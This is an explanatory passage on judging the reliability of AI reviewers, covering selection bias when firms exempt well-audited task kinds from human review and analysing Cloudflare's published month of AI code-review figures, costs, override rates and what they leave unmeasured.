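A firm might instead drop review only for the kinds of work with the best records, but some of those records will be due to luck. In Lijo's example, an AI is right 80% of the time on each kind of task. If the firm audits ten drafts of each kind and calls it reliable when at least nine are correct, about 38% of the kinds qualify, and their average accuracy appears to be 93%. The firm should therefore choose which kinds of work to exempt using one set of audits and confirm the choice with another, much as Li and Hai set their voting thresholds on half of their items and tested them on the rest.

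### A month of AI code review at Cloudflare

Published accounts of real review layers rarely include these measurements. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) is one of the more detailed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has up to seven specialised AI reviewers check each proposed code change, covering areas such as security and performance. A coordinating AI removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and can block the change.

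Cloudflare gives these figures for 10 March to 9 April 2026.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code changes reviewed | 48,095 |
| Review runs | 131,246 |
| Average cost per run | $1.19 |
| Median time per run | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Findings | 159,103 |
| Overrides by engineers | 288 (0.6% of changes) |

The system reviewed each change 2.7 times on average, because it ran again when engineers submitted corrections. Computing therefore cost about $3.25 per change, or $156,000 for the month, not counting the engineers' time. If engineers spent one minute reading and answering each finding, at $60 an hour, their time would cost about as much as the computing.

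The delay figure covers only the AI's part of the process. Cloudflare says changes often used to wait hours for a first review. But the AI doesn't replace human reviewers, and the company doesn't say how long changes now take to merge.

Many of the objections could have been wrong even though the override rate is low. Engineers need an override only when the system blocks a change, and Cloudflare doesn't say how often that happens. Engineers overrode 60% of the blocks if the system blocked 1% of changes, but only 6% if it blocked 10%. They can also dismiss a finding by replying that they won't fix it, or make an unnecessary correction because that is quicker than arguing, and neither would count as an override.

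The figures also can't show how many errors the system missed, because the number of findings depends on how many errors the changes contained, how many the system caught and how many findings were false alarms. Cloudflare says the reviewers struggle with changes that affect several systems and with bugs that depend on precise timing, but it gives no detection rate for any kind of error. Auditing 1,000 randomly chosen approved changes, about 2% of the month's total, would give a first estimate of how many bad changes got through.
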